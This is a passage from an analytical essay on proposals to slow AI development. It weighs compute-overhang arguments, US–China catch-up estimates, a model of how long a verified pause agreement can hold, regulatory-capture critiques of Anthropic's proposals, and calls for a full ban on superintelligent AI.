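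Two online comments on the essay put rough numbers on this trade. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause now would lose about three months later, because hardware keeps improving in the meantime. Another thought that a month during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as a month before it. If a month before takeoff counts as one unit, the pause gains six units and loses 30. But if takeoff has already begun, the six months gained are worth 60 units, and the same reasoning favours slowing down. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic therefore weakens the overhang argument considerably. The arrival of strong Chinese developers also weakens it, because the chance for a few Western companies to cooperate has mostly passed.

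Another commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. This weakens both sides' arguments, since regulators can't be sure of choosing one either.

Larsen and colleagues agree that a perplexity limit would create an overhang, because companies would go on discovering better algorithms without using them. Somebody could also steal those algorithms. But they point out that almost every way of slowing AI leaves some overhang, and that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Regulators can reduce the overhang by lifting the limit gradually, or by limiting research on pretraining algorithms as well.

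### China and the clock on an agreement

If American companies alone slow down, China might overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. Slowing down could even protect the lead by giving American companies time to improve their security. They cannot yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so in a race China might get the most dangerous ones soon after American companies build them.

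Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also estimates that a follower would catch up with a halted leader in 12 months, but this is not independent support because he fitted his model to the AI Futures Project's estimate. In the model, if China keeps racing, the nine-month rule and the risk cap raise the global risk of catastrophe even as they lower the risk from American companies. This is because both slow development late in the takeoff, when a rival can catch up at a high level of capability. Minimum computing shares spread the delay more evenly. The AI Futures Project wants the delay to come late because time is most useful then, so the best American rule depends on whether China is also slowing.

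An agreement between the two countries avoids that problem, but each must be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Gan finds that this gets harder the longer a pause lasts. If both countries stop improving their models while their computing power keeps doubling every six months, each has 16 times as much after two years. In his model, research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a country that secretly restarts then does research about four times as fast as it would have at the start of the pause. The time it needs to reach the frozen frontier falls from 12 months to 5.7, leaving its rival less time to find out and react.

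A shorter response time requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, that happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls to 6.9 months. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. If instead monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

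The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, far longer than any of these. The numbers are illustrative and depend on assumed national payoffs, so they are weak evidence about how long a real agreement would hold. The mechanism is more persuasive, because it depends only on computing power continuing to grow. It suggests pairing a pause on training with a limit on new chips or data centres. *AI 2040* includes a plan called "mutually assured compute destruction" for the spare computing power, to prevent a sudden leap in AI progress if the deal collapses.

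Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Including that risk would make agreements harder to reach, unless inspectors can confirm compliance without learning much else.

### Incumbents and an unwilling government

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that when rules apply to companies rich enough to employ many lawyers, those companies get to write the rules and keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just listed in an $81 billion offering can afford audits and waiting periods, which are much harder on a company still trying to reach the frontier.

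Amodei replies that his law would exempt smaller companies. The exemption would protect most start-ups, but not the few that could become serious competitors. The waiting period probably hurts leaders more than followers, since it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones. Audits burden newcomers more than the waiting period does, because an audit costs about the same whatever the company's size, but the government could pay for them.

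Critics also doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches its essays. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. But six weeks before the second essay, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise the part about state laws.

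The federal government may not want to slow AI. In September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press and CBS News reported, and the accord he signed that month with six companies is voluntary. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto their bills. His opposition to slowing AI also makes private agreements harder. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. The AI Futures Project thinks state governments, or companies acting together, could still enforce some of its proposals, and recommends starting with trials of small safety shares.

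### Would anything short of a full stop be enough?

Some critics think pacing doesn't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar replied to Amodei's second essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If Yudkowsky is right that alignment must succeed on the first critical attempt, a 90-day wait gives researchers 90 more days to work on a problem that may take decades to solve.

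Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. The first argument applies to a pause by the United States alone, but much less to one that includes China. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that everybody joined. Such a pause would need inspectors in both the United States and China, but a worldwide speed limit would need them too. The difficulty of verification therefore does not clearly favour a speed limit over a pause.

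*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a position between the two. It accepts that restraint involves uncertainties and trade-offs, and that new evidence could count against a particular slowdown. It still recommends starting now to build the ability to restrain AI development, because even limited or temporary restraint could matter a great deal. This argument supports monitoring and audits more strongly than it supports any particular speed, because a government would need them whether it wanted to slow AI or stop it.

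Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei hasn't explained why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out if it can't.
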